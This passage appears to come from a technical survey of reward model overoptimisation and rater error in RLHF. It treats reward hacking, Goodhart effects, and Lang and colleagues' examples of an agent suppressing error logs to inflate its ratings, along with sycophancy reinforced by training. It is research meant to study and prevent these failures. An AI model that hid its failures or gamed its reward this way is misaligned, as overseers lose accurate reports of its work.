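| Reference policy | 0.1% | 1.004 | 0.999 |
| Trained, $\beta=2$ | 0.7% | 1.03 | 0.993 |
| Trained, $\beta=1$ | 5% | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| Trained, $\beta=0.5$ | 75% | 4.00 | 0.25 |

The system trained at $\beta=0.5$ is rated four times as high as the reference policy, but three quarters of its outputs are false. The average rating error has grown from 0.005 to about 3.7, even though raters would still give each output the same rating. The share of false outputs also rises abruptly as $\beta$ falls, from 5% at $\beta=1$ to half at about $\beta=0.58$, so a good result at one setting is weak evidence that a slightly lower setting will also do well.

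Checking more reference outputs beforehand might not have helped. A reviewer who checked 1,000 random ones against the truth would have had a 37% chance of finding no falsehoods. One falsehood in the sample would have given an average error of 0.005, which looks harmless.

If raters instead undervalue a kind of good answer, training makes such answers rarer. The system loses something useful, but the error affects fewer and fewer outputs rather than growing. The experiments with faulty verifiers showed a similar asymmetry.

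A stricter limit on the average error would not rule out the problem. Suppose one reference output in a million is a worthless falsehood. If raters scored falsehoods 13.8 points higher than sound outputs, then at $\beta=1$ falsehoods would make up half of the trained system's outputs, even though the average error before training was about 0.000015. To guarantee a good result, a developer also needs to know how large the worst errors are, or to limit how far the policy can move towards them.

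### What a guarantee has to assume

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues called two rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise the average of one while lowering the average of the other. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe this condition as very restrictive, because the two rewards must rank all policies in the same order unless one is trivial. No realistic set of ratings will rank every possible policy correctly, so a useful guarantee has to restrict the policies it covers.

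Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan define both reasonable proxies and reward hacking relative to a base policy in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). In RLHF, the base policy would be the reference policy. A proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, is reasonable if the two are positively correlated on what the base policy does. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In their traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but a policy trained to maximise average speed can still do worse than typical human drivers on the true reward.

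The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let $\rho$ be their correlation there. If training raises the proxy by $G$, the true reward changes by at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\left(G-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1$$

Like the KL divergence, $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, but it grows much faster when the policy concentrates on outputs that were rare there. The correlation limits the mismatch between the two rewards only on average over the reference policy's outputs, so a policy with a large $\chi^2$ may have concentrated on outputs where the mismatch is large.

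A low average error does not even ensure a positive correlation. In the example above, all sound outputs get the same rating, so the ratings differ only because of the falsehoods, and the correlation is −1. Gans gives an example in which training does harm despite a strongly positive correlation.

In that example, a system can give three answers. The reference policy gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The answers have true chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 of being acceptable. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that is strong in the third answer, so the three answers earn 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88 under the reference policy, because the third answer, which is the least likely to be acceptable but earns the highest reward, is rare. Gans works out the first and last rows of the table below,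 and the rest follow from the formula for $\pi^*$.

| Policy | Third answer's share | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference policy | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| Trained, $\beta=0.1$ | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| Trained, $\beta=0.035$ | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| Trained, $\beta=0.01$ | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| Trained, $\beta=0.005$ | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Limit as $\beta$ approaches 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

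Training initially replaces the second answer with the first, which improves acceptability. Once the second answer has almost disappeared, the reward can rise further only if the third is used more. Acceptability therefore rises and then falls, while the reward rises throughout. The correlation guarantee separates the two phases fairly well. At $\beta=0.035$, the guaranteed gain in acceptability is at least 0.56 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 0.76. In the limit, the bound on the loss is 2.4, and the actual loss is 2.2.

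Gans generalises this in a proposition on Goodhart amplification. Suppose that the reward is the sum of true value $t$ and an error $b$. (Gans gives the two parts separate weights, which $t$ and $b$ absorb here.) After training, the share of outputs with true value $t$ is proportional to

$$p_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)\;\times\;e^{t/\beta}\;\times\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{b/\beta}\mid t\big]$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)$ is their share among reference outputs. The last factor is the average boost that errors give to outputs of that value. If errors are distributed in the same way among good and bad outputs, this factor is the same for every $t$ and cancels, so training still raises quality. If the largest errors are concentrated among bad outputs, the factor favours bad outputs, and as $\beta$ falls it can outweigh $e^{t/\beta}$.

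The proposition assumes that the error is additive and that training has fully optimised the policy. It does not show that quality will fall, because that depends on how errors are distributed among bad outputs, which a developer would have to measure.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how the size of the rarest errors affects how well the KL penalty works. They proved that some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the base model when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution.

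A calculation shows why the penalty fails. Suppose the share of reference outputs with an error above $u$ is $1/u^2$, a heavy tail. If a policy produces an output with an error above one million once in every 100,000 answers, its average reward rises by at least 10. Almost all its answers are the same as before, so they are no more useful, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.00015. If the share were $e^{-u}$, a light tail, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10.

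Kwa and colleagues found that when error is light-tailed, optimal policies can become arbitrarily useful as developers relax the penalty. They searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails, though they warn that future sources of reward may differ. Light tails alone don't prevent value from collapsing. It collapses in the example with the persuasive falsehoods, where no error exceeds 5 points, because no output is worth more than 1 and the only errors are on the worst outputs. A fixed rating scale limits how far a person can overrate an answer, so heavy tails are more of a concern for reward models, whose scores usually have no upper limit.

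### Experiments on overoptimisation

Researchers call the rise and fall in Gans's table overoptimisation, and they had seen it in language models well before 2026, for example in Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 experiment with summaries. That experiment is unusually direct evidence because people judged the results, but human judgments are too expensive for mapping the whole curve under many conditions.

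In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI therefore replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy reward models, and it also scored the systems optimised against them. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward followed simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

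The first curve applies when the system writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the best, and the second applies when reinforcement learning changes the policy. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. On the best-of-$n$ curve, the gain peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at $d=a/b$. A developer who goes to four times the ideal KL divergence therefore loses the whole gain.

In this design, the gold model is correct by definition, so a fall in gold reward reflects only the proxy's errors in predicting the gold model, not errors in the ratings themselves. If people consistently preferred confident falsehoods, a gold model trained to imitate them would score those falsehoods higher too, and the gold reward could keep rising as the answers became less true. The results also depend on a gold score that real developers don't have. They see the proxy's score, which doesn't show when the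 gold score peaks.

Model size does not have a consistent effect. According to the summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, while policy size mattered little in a comparison of two sizes. With methods such as DPO, a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. In other experiments, however, more capable agents often exploited a badly specified reward more, earning a higher proxy reward and a lower true one.

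Aouad and colleagues asked how far a given amount of rating data allows a developer to optimise. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most $K$, then however cleverly the developer uses the data,

$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

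Here $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the current prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The data give no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these, and the best of $n$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average. The KL limit is similar, because optimising beyond roughly $K=\log(pM)$ uses no further information and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

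To test this, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The training data contained up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts from Arena. For each of 128 new prompts, the proxy chose among up to 8,192 answers, and the researchers recorded the peak gold reward, meaning the highest reached at any number of candidates. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, and this formula explained 97–99% of the peak's variation when the labels were clean. More data therefore raises the peak slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy.

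The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change about a third of the labels. That noise was random, so the result does not extend to systematic errors. The researchers leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

Familiar test data can also hide differences between reward models. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared ordinary reward models with the one implicit in DPO, which scores an answer by how much more likely training has made it:

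$$r_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The two kinds of model were about equally accurate on new examples from the training dataset, where the ordinary model was ahead in 52% of the experiments. Both were less accurate on datasets from other sources, where the ordinary model was ahead in 95%.

The researchers tested the reward models separately on unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the answers, they kept the same prompts and had a different language model respond. The ordinary reward model did better than the implicit one in both cases. It also gave better results when the reward models were used to choose the preferred answers in two further rounds of DPO on a small model. The small model's win rate against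 GPT-4 on a standard test rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the ordinary reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. Comparing the two reward models only on familiar data would have given a developer no reason to prefer either.

### Staying within the checked region

One remedy is to keep the system from producing outputs that the reward model can't score reliably. The KL penalty does this only crudely, because it penalizes distance from the reference policy whether or not the reward model is accurate there. A strong penalty therefore also blocks safe improvements, while a weak one allows outputs whose scores are unreliable. Another common approach is to train several reward models and distrust outputs on which they disagree, but models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

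In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to directly identify the region covered by the reward model's training data. Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in the answers it was trained on. A token is supported if it has some chance of appearing at that point in such an answer, and an answer is supported if all its tokens are. During reinforcement learning, the method gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. In theory, the policy then improves steadily until it is the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

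To check whether support predicts reliability, Dai and colleagues collected the answers a system produced during ordinary RLHF and paired them with the initial model's answers to the same prompts. The proxy reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported answers, about the same as on its test set. With unsupported answers it agreed on only 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on, so the system was producing more of the answers on which its reward model was least reliable.

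The extra output adds little computation, but the restriction can make answers worse. A correct and original answer may need tokens that nobody used in the training data, and the method treats it like a bad answer. Developers also need to choose a probability cut-off, because a language model gives almost every token some probability.

The method assumes that ratings are reliable inside the region, which is a strong assumption when raters make systematic errors. The persuasive falsehoods in the worked example come from the reference policy, and the raters have scored answers like them. These falsehoods could be entirely inside the region, and training would still make them more common. The accuracy figures above cannot reveal this problem because they were calculated using a gold model's scores as the truth.

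### Collecting fresh ratings

Developers can also extend the checked region by having people rate the trained system's outputs, then refitting the reward model and training again. This is efficient because optimisation makes rare errors common. Suppose the score of 5 for falsehoods in the worked example was the reward model's mistake, and people would have given them a 0. A reviewer might have read 1,000 reference outputs without finding a falsehood. At $\beta=0.5$, three in four of the trained system's outputs are falsehoods, so ten new ratings would almost certainly expose the mistake.

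According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on updated human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each further round brings a smaller gain. Each round also needs new comparisons from human raters. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per comparison, 10,000 cost at least $10,000, and specialised subjects cost more. Between rounds, the system produces outputs that no one has rated, so an error can grow until the next round begins.

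A reward model that developers have corrected in this way may also be accurate only for the system they corrected it on. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues took reward models learned alongside one agent and used them to train new agents from scratch. They studied the resulting failures, which they call relearning failures, in simple grid-like tasks and simulated control tasks. These failures probably occur because the original agent's behaviour determined which cases people rated, and a new agent encounters different ones. The experiments did not involve language models, but they are a reason to collect new ratings before using an old reward model on a new system.

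New ratings correct a reward model's errors in predicting how people will rate, but not the errors people make when rating. If raters give persuasive falsehoods a 5, they will do so again in the next round. The new data will then add many more examples of the same wrong score, and a developer may take the reward model's agreement with the new ratings as a sign that the scores are accurate.

### Sending people the cases in conflict

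Because human attention is scarce, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, propose spending it where the base model and the reward model disagree. For each prompt, the base model writes several answers. Each answer gets a conflict score:

$$\left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}-\frac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ are calculated across the answers to that prompt, which puts the rewards and log-probabilities on the same scale. The score is high when the reward model gives a high reward to an answer that the base model was unlikely to write, or a low reward to one that it was likely to write. The method also checks how differently the two models rank all the answers. The prompts with the most conflict go to people, whose judgments then refine the reward model before further training.

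Such a conflict can have a harmless cause, since the reward model may have learned something the base model has not. In other cases, neither has learned enough to assess the answer. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asked how to dispose of toxic chemicals without being noticed, and the answer gave practical advice. The base model assigned the answer a low probability, perhaps for unrelated reasons. The reward model scored it highly because its training data did not cover environmental damage. Reinforcement learning would have pushed the system towards that answer.

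Liu and colleagues tested the method with deliberately incomplete models. For the safety task, they trained the base model on 7 categories of harm and the reward model on 8, with only one category in common. They compared selecting cases by conflict with selecting the same number at random, and with ordinary training without extra feedback. The table shows the results with feedback from a stronger reward model, at the conflict threshold that worked best on each task.

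| Extra feedback | Safety cost (lower is better) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Randomly chosen cases | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Cases with high conflict | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Choosing cases by conflict beat random choice at every threshold reported in this comparison, but the size of the advantage is harder to interpret. On the safety task, random selection also improved greatly at the highest threshold, from 2.27 to −0.64, even though a higher threshold meant fewer cases to learn from. So something other than the choice of cases must have contributed to the results.

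The "human" feedback in this test came from stronger reward models or GPT-4o, not from people. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find cases where a weak reward model differs from a better judge, but not that hurried or biased raters would judge those cases correctly. Unusual cases may be harder for them than average ones. The researchers also assumed an unlimited feedback budget, although the method is meant to save human effort.

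The method can find a falsehood only if it appears in the sampled answers. These tests sampled eight answers per prompt, so a falsehood that makes up 0.1% of outputs would appear for fewer than one prompt in a hundred. Sampling more answers would catch more of these rare falsehoods, but each extra answer has to be generated and scored.

The method does not send people the cases in which the base model and the reward model agree. Liu and colleagues consider these cases low-risk, on the grounds that a strong base model's behaviour is generally trustworthy and the reward merely reinforces it. But a base model can be sycophantic before reinforcement learning begins, which counts against this assumption. When the base model readily flatters the user and the reward model scores the flattery highly, the conflict score is low, and training strengthens the flattery without any further human check.

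## Correcting ratings with a model of the rater

A developer who knew how raters go wrong could correct for their systematic errors, just as a shopkeeper whose scale reads 10 grams too high can subtract 10 grams from each reading. But the shopkeeper can measure the scale's error with a known weight, while the developer may have only the ratings and no correct answers to check them against.

### One set of ratings, many explanations

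Suppose that raters give an answer 7 out of 10 on average. In the notation used earlier, the average rating is the rating target $t(x)$ plus the systematic error $b(x)$, so both of these explanations fit:

$$t(x)=7,\qquad b(x)=0$$
$$t(x)=4,\qquad b(x)=3$$

A high rating can mean that raters judged a good answer accurately or that they overrated a persuasive but faulty one. More ratings would give a more precise estimate of the sum of the answer's quality and the raters' error, but would not show how much each contributes.

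Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so even an observer who could predict every choice a person will ever make could not deduce from those choices what the person wants.

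Take a rater who always picks the longer of two answers. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Longer answers | Picks what they want |
| Shorter answers | Picks the opposite of what they want |
| Neither in particular | Picks the longer one out of habit |

Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out explanations like the three above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the wants and the planner together. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and explanations like these add only a few lines of code to a description of the behaviour itself, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing an explanation also adds little to the program's length, because putting one minus sign in front of the wants and another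 in front of the planner leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one study, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and their proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has managed to define precisely.

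The result rules out inferring values without any assumptions about people, but modest assumptions may be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about wants and planners would make it possible to infer the rest from data. People constantly judge what others want and where others slip up, and they often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. For example, assuming that raters usually pick what they want excludes the second row of the table, but it does not determine whether a preference for long answers is a want or a habit, or whether the 7 contains an error of 3 points. Answering those questions requires an assumption about the particular error.

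Paul Christiano has argued that modelling human mistakes is the hard part of inferring human goals. A system that only has to predict people can copy their mistakes, but one meant to do better than its raters has to identify which of their choices were mistakes. Modelling the mistakes is easier when the developer knows what causes them, for instance that raters could not see everything the system did.

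### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this case, which they call partial observability. Their rater has sound values and reasons sensibly but sees only an observation $o$, such as a log file. The rater then forms a belief $B(h\mid o)$, the probability of each sequence of events $h$ that might lie behind the observation. If $G(h)$ is the true value of those events, the rater values the observation at

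$$G_{\text{obs}}(o)=\sum_h B(h\mid o)\,G(h)$$

Ordinary RLHF treats the rater's rating as the value of what actually happened, so it trains the system to produce whatever looks best to them.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. The rater reads only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, in which case a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. Relative to stopping after the drivers, a visible failure is worth −5 and a hidden one −6, because the rater objects to concealment. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater has to guess whether the agent stopped or hid a failure.

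| Rater's suspicion of a hidden failure | How a hidden failure looks | How a visible failure looks | What training favours |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 50% | −3 | −5 | Hiding errors |
| 83% | −5 | −5 | Neither |
| 90% | −5.4 | −5 | Showing errors |

At 50% suspicion, hiding a failure improves its apparent value from −5 to −3 while reducing its true value from −5 to −6. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the system looks better because the rater overestimates it more. The definition doesn't require intent. If the extra penalty for concealment is $r$, hiding a failure looks better to the rater than logging it whenever the suspicion is below $5/(5+r)$. With the penalty of 1 used here, training favours an honest log only if the rater is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure.

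The rater's 50% suspicion may have been accurate before training. But once the agent has learned to attempt every installation with its errors hidden, a silent log always means failure, so the rater's belief is out of date. Lang and colleagues note that a rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly would judge it correctly on average.

Greater suspicion causes a different problem. When CUDA is unlikely to install, the agent should stop after the drivers. A rater with 90% suspicion scores the missing CUDA record at −5.4, even though the agent is hiding nothing, so training pushes the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to leave a record of it. In another example, the agent fills the log with details the rater doesn't want in order to prove that it installed a package. In both cases, the agent gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating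 its performance, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification.

They prove that if the observation depends only on what happened, and RLHF favours a worse policy over the best one, at least one of these two problems must occur. For any policy,

$$\text{apparent value}-\text{true value}=\text{overestimation}-\text{underestimation}$$

where each term is an average over what the policy does. The policy that RLHF favours has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so the left-hand side is larger. The rater must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

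A developer who knows the rater's beliefs can treat each rating as a judgment of what the rater thought had happened. Lang and colleagues tested this in four versions of their examples, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF led to the wrong action in all four, and the corrected method led to the right one in three. It failed on the CUDA task with 50% suspicion. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function that assigns a very high value to success with errors suppressed can therefore fit the ratings, and an agent trained on it would keep suppressing errors. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted a similar ambiguity there.

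### Modelling what the rater believed

Outside such small examples, nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program works or has a security vulnerability. They apply this to the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. If the developer knows that raters thought the hand was holding the ball, the raters' approval is evidence that they value holding the ball, and training can reward actually holding it.

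Their belief model lists the features that matter to the rater. For each output $x$ it gives a vector $\lambda(x)$ of how strongly each feature is actually present, and for each observation $o$ a vector $\varepsilon(o)$ of how strongly the rater believes each feature to be present. If the vector $w$ contains the value that the rater places on each feature, the true value and the rating are

$$t(x)=\lambda(x)\cdot w\qquad\qquad s(o)=\varepsilon(o)\cdot w$$

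Because the same $w$ appears in both formulas, the developer can work out $w$ from the ratings and the rater's beliefs, then apply it to the actual features.

In a simplified version of one of Lang and Forré's examples, two programs both work and both have a vulnerability, but the rater notices the vulnerability only in the second.

| Program | Actual features | Features the rater believes in | Rating |
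|---|---|---|---:|
| First | Works, vulnerable | Works | 4 |
| Second | Works, vulnerable | Works, vulnerable | −6 |

The first rating shows that the rater values a working program at 4. The second shows that a vulnerability changes the value by −10. The first program is therefore worth −6, although the rater gave it a 4. Without the second program, the ratings would fit any value for vulnerabilities, including a positive one, and a system trained on a positive value would write vulnerable code on purpose.

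Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ratings determine the true value of every output. This holds if the actual features of every output are a weighted sum of the belief vectors for the observations the rater judged. The condition is also necessary if $w$ could be anything. In practice, a model can be complete even if raters often overlook a flaw, as long as they recognise it in some cases.

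Prior knowledge can replace some ratings. In an example about stories for a child called Alice, four ratings determine how much she likes rule-breaking, non-linear plots, scariness and moral lessons. Three are enough if the developer already knows that she likes scariness exactly as much as she dislikes moral lessons.

The method requires the developer to know which features matter to the rater, which of them each output has, and what the rater believed about each output. For example, the developer can't know that the rater missed the vulnerability in the first program without knowing that it is there. Lang and Forré acknowledge that a belief model is useful only if it is easier to know than the values themselves. A model whose only feature is "goodness" would fit any ratings, but nobody could specify it without already knowing which outputs are good.

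One proposal is to use a capable AI model to represent both the actual features of an output and the features the rater believes it has. The model's internal activations when it reads the full output would stand in for the actual features. To represent the rater's beliefs, developers could prompt the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They would fit weights that predict the ratings from the activations representing the rater's beliefs, then apply those weights to the activations representing the actual features.

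Lang and Forré present no experiment on this proposal and call simulating the rater's beliefs its most speculative part. A model can imitate what a person would say without its internal activations matching what the person believes. If the prompted model's activations still represented a vulnerability that the rater missed, the developer would wrongly conclude that the rater had seen the vulnerability and approved of it.

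### Harsh and lenient raters

Researchers in educational testing have long had to compare essays scored by different people, some stricter than others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply one of their standard tools, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of AI outputs. It estimates the quality of each output and the severity of each rater together:

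$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_j-\tau_{jk}$$

Here $P_{nijk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives output $n$ a score of $k$ on criterion $i$. The quality of the output is $\theta_n$, the strictness of the criterion is $\delta_i$, and the severity of the rater is $\rho_j$. The term $\tau_{jk}$ describes how the rater uses the scale, such as whether they avoid very high and very low scores. If one rater's severity is 1 higher than another's and they are otherwise alike, the more severe rater's odds of giving a score of $k$ instead of $k-1$ are about 63% lower. Raters have to score some of the same outputs, because otherwise there is no way to tell whether a low score comes from a severe rater or a poor output.

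Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the ratings of news summaries that OpenAI released with the 2020 summarisation experiment described earlier. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI systems, for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. T5, a model trained on example summaries, ranked highest among the AI systems on raw averages. After the correction, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above all the other systems and the summaries written by people. One of the two had been scored by relatively severe raters, including one who mostly used the middle of the scale.

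The change in ranking shows that the choice of raters can affect which system a developer selects. The corrected ranking may still be wrong, because the study had no outside standard of quality to check it against. The researchers also fitted the model separately for each system, because they could not estimate a version that included the system as a factor, and this makes comparisons between systems less certain. They call the work a proof of concept.

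The Rasch model measures a rater's severity only relative to other raters, because adding the same amount to every $\theta_n$ and every $\rho_j$ leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. Such a uniform shift doesn't affect how outputs rank, but an error that raters share can distort the ranking if it affects some outputs more than others.

Suppose a persuasive but faulty answer deserves a 4 and a plain, sound one deserves a 6. One rater scores everything 1 point too high, and another scores everything 1 point too low. Both also add 3 points to the persuasive answer.

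| Answer | Lenient rater | Severe rater | After correcting for severity | True value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Persuasive but faulty | 8 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Plain and sound | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The correction recovers both raters' severity exactly but still ranks the faulty answer first. The model has only one number for each answer's quality, so an error that both raters make about an answer becomes part of its estimated quality. A third rater who noticed the fault in the persuasive answer would disagree with the other two, but the ratings alone would not show who was right.

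### Estimating the reliability of each rating

Other methods estimate how far to trust each rating. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* describes several that extend the Bradley–Terry model, among them one that gives each rater a trust parameter. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) writes the probability that rater $k$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ as

$$P_k(i\succ j)=\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(r_i-r_j)\big)$$

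where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the items' rewards. A rater with a large positive $\alpha_k$ nearly always picks the better item, one with $\alpha_k=0$ guesses, and one with a negative $\alpha_k$ tends to pick the worse one. A related method, Crowd-BT, can detect malicious raters who reverse their answers and can turn those answers the right way round. But if every $\alpha_k$ and every reward changes sign, the predictions stay the same. This is the reversed explanation from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, and only an assumption that most raters are trustworthy rules it out.

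Reliability can also depend on the item being rated. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) traces this idea to models by Raykar and colleagues and Whitehill and colleagues, which estimate the difficulty of each item together with the competence of each rater. Such models can learn to give little weight to votes on items where people are close to guessing. They are less able to detect an item that misleads nearly everyone, because raters may agree on it as often as on ordinary items, as in the earlier example of majority votes.

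*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, proposes modelling the rater's knowledge and judgment directly. It adjusts the Bradley–Terry model according to how well a rater's feedback is likely to match the rater's true preferences. One simple way is to let the model's reliability parameter, $\alpha$, vary with the comparison. If 73% of raters prefer an answer and $\alpha$ is 1, the reward gap is 1. If the facts are hard to check and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the same split implies a gap of 2, because less reliable raters split more evenly over a gap of any given size. In a test with raters who were likely to be unreliable, the paper's method produced preference models that gave more weight to factual accuracy than those produced by existing methods.

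This kind of adjustment changes how much weight a majority gets, but it reverses the majority's judgment only if $\alpha$ is negative. To justify a negative $\alpha$ for misleading items, a developer would have to know in advance that the majority is usually wrong about them.

### When the model of the rater is wrong

Ordinary RLHF already models the rater with the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often and make only random mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to test what happens when that assumption is false. Some biases made a person's goals harder to infer and others made them easier to infer, but these differences were small compared with the damage from wrongly assuming noisy rationality.

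In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A system that assumes the person saw both rewards infers that the nearby one can't be much smaller than the distant one, but it avoids this mistake if its model of the person includes their short-sightedness.

No model of the rater will be exactly right, so it matters how much small inaccuracies affect the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, for systems that infer a reward by watching people act. They first show that when actions can vary continuously, as in steering, a model of a person can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to a badly wrong reward. Their proof changes the person's behaviour only at the precise actions that happen to be in the data,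 a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

Their second result gives a guarantee under an extra condition. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that define the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ the numbers that the system infers. Then, on average over datasets,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

The KL divergence on the right measures how much the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ differs from the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving this divergence halves the bound on the squared error. The constant $c$ comes from the condition, which is called strong log-concavity and requires behaviour to respond smoothly to reward. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues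 found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but in their experiments many natural biases satisfied it. In grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including a test with real people's play, small errors in the assumed model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

These results concern demonstrations, so they apply to ratings only by analogy. Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for raters with partial information. If the ratings leave no ambiguity about values, a small enough error in the beliefs attributed to raters causes an error in the inferred values that is at most a fixed multiple of it. That multiple can be large when raters barely notice a feature.

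Suppose again that a working program is worth 4 and a vulnerability changes its value by −10. If raters fully recognise the vulnerability, their belief in it has a strength of 1 and they rate the program −6. A developer who assumes a strength of 0.95 then infers that the vulnerability changes the value by about −10.5. If the raters' belief has a strength of only 0.1, they rate the program 3, and a developer who assumes 0.05 infers a change of −20. The developer's assumption is off by 0.05 in both cases, but in the second the error doubles the inferred change. This kind of correction is therefore least reliable for the flaws that raters most often miss.

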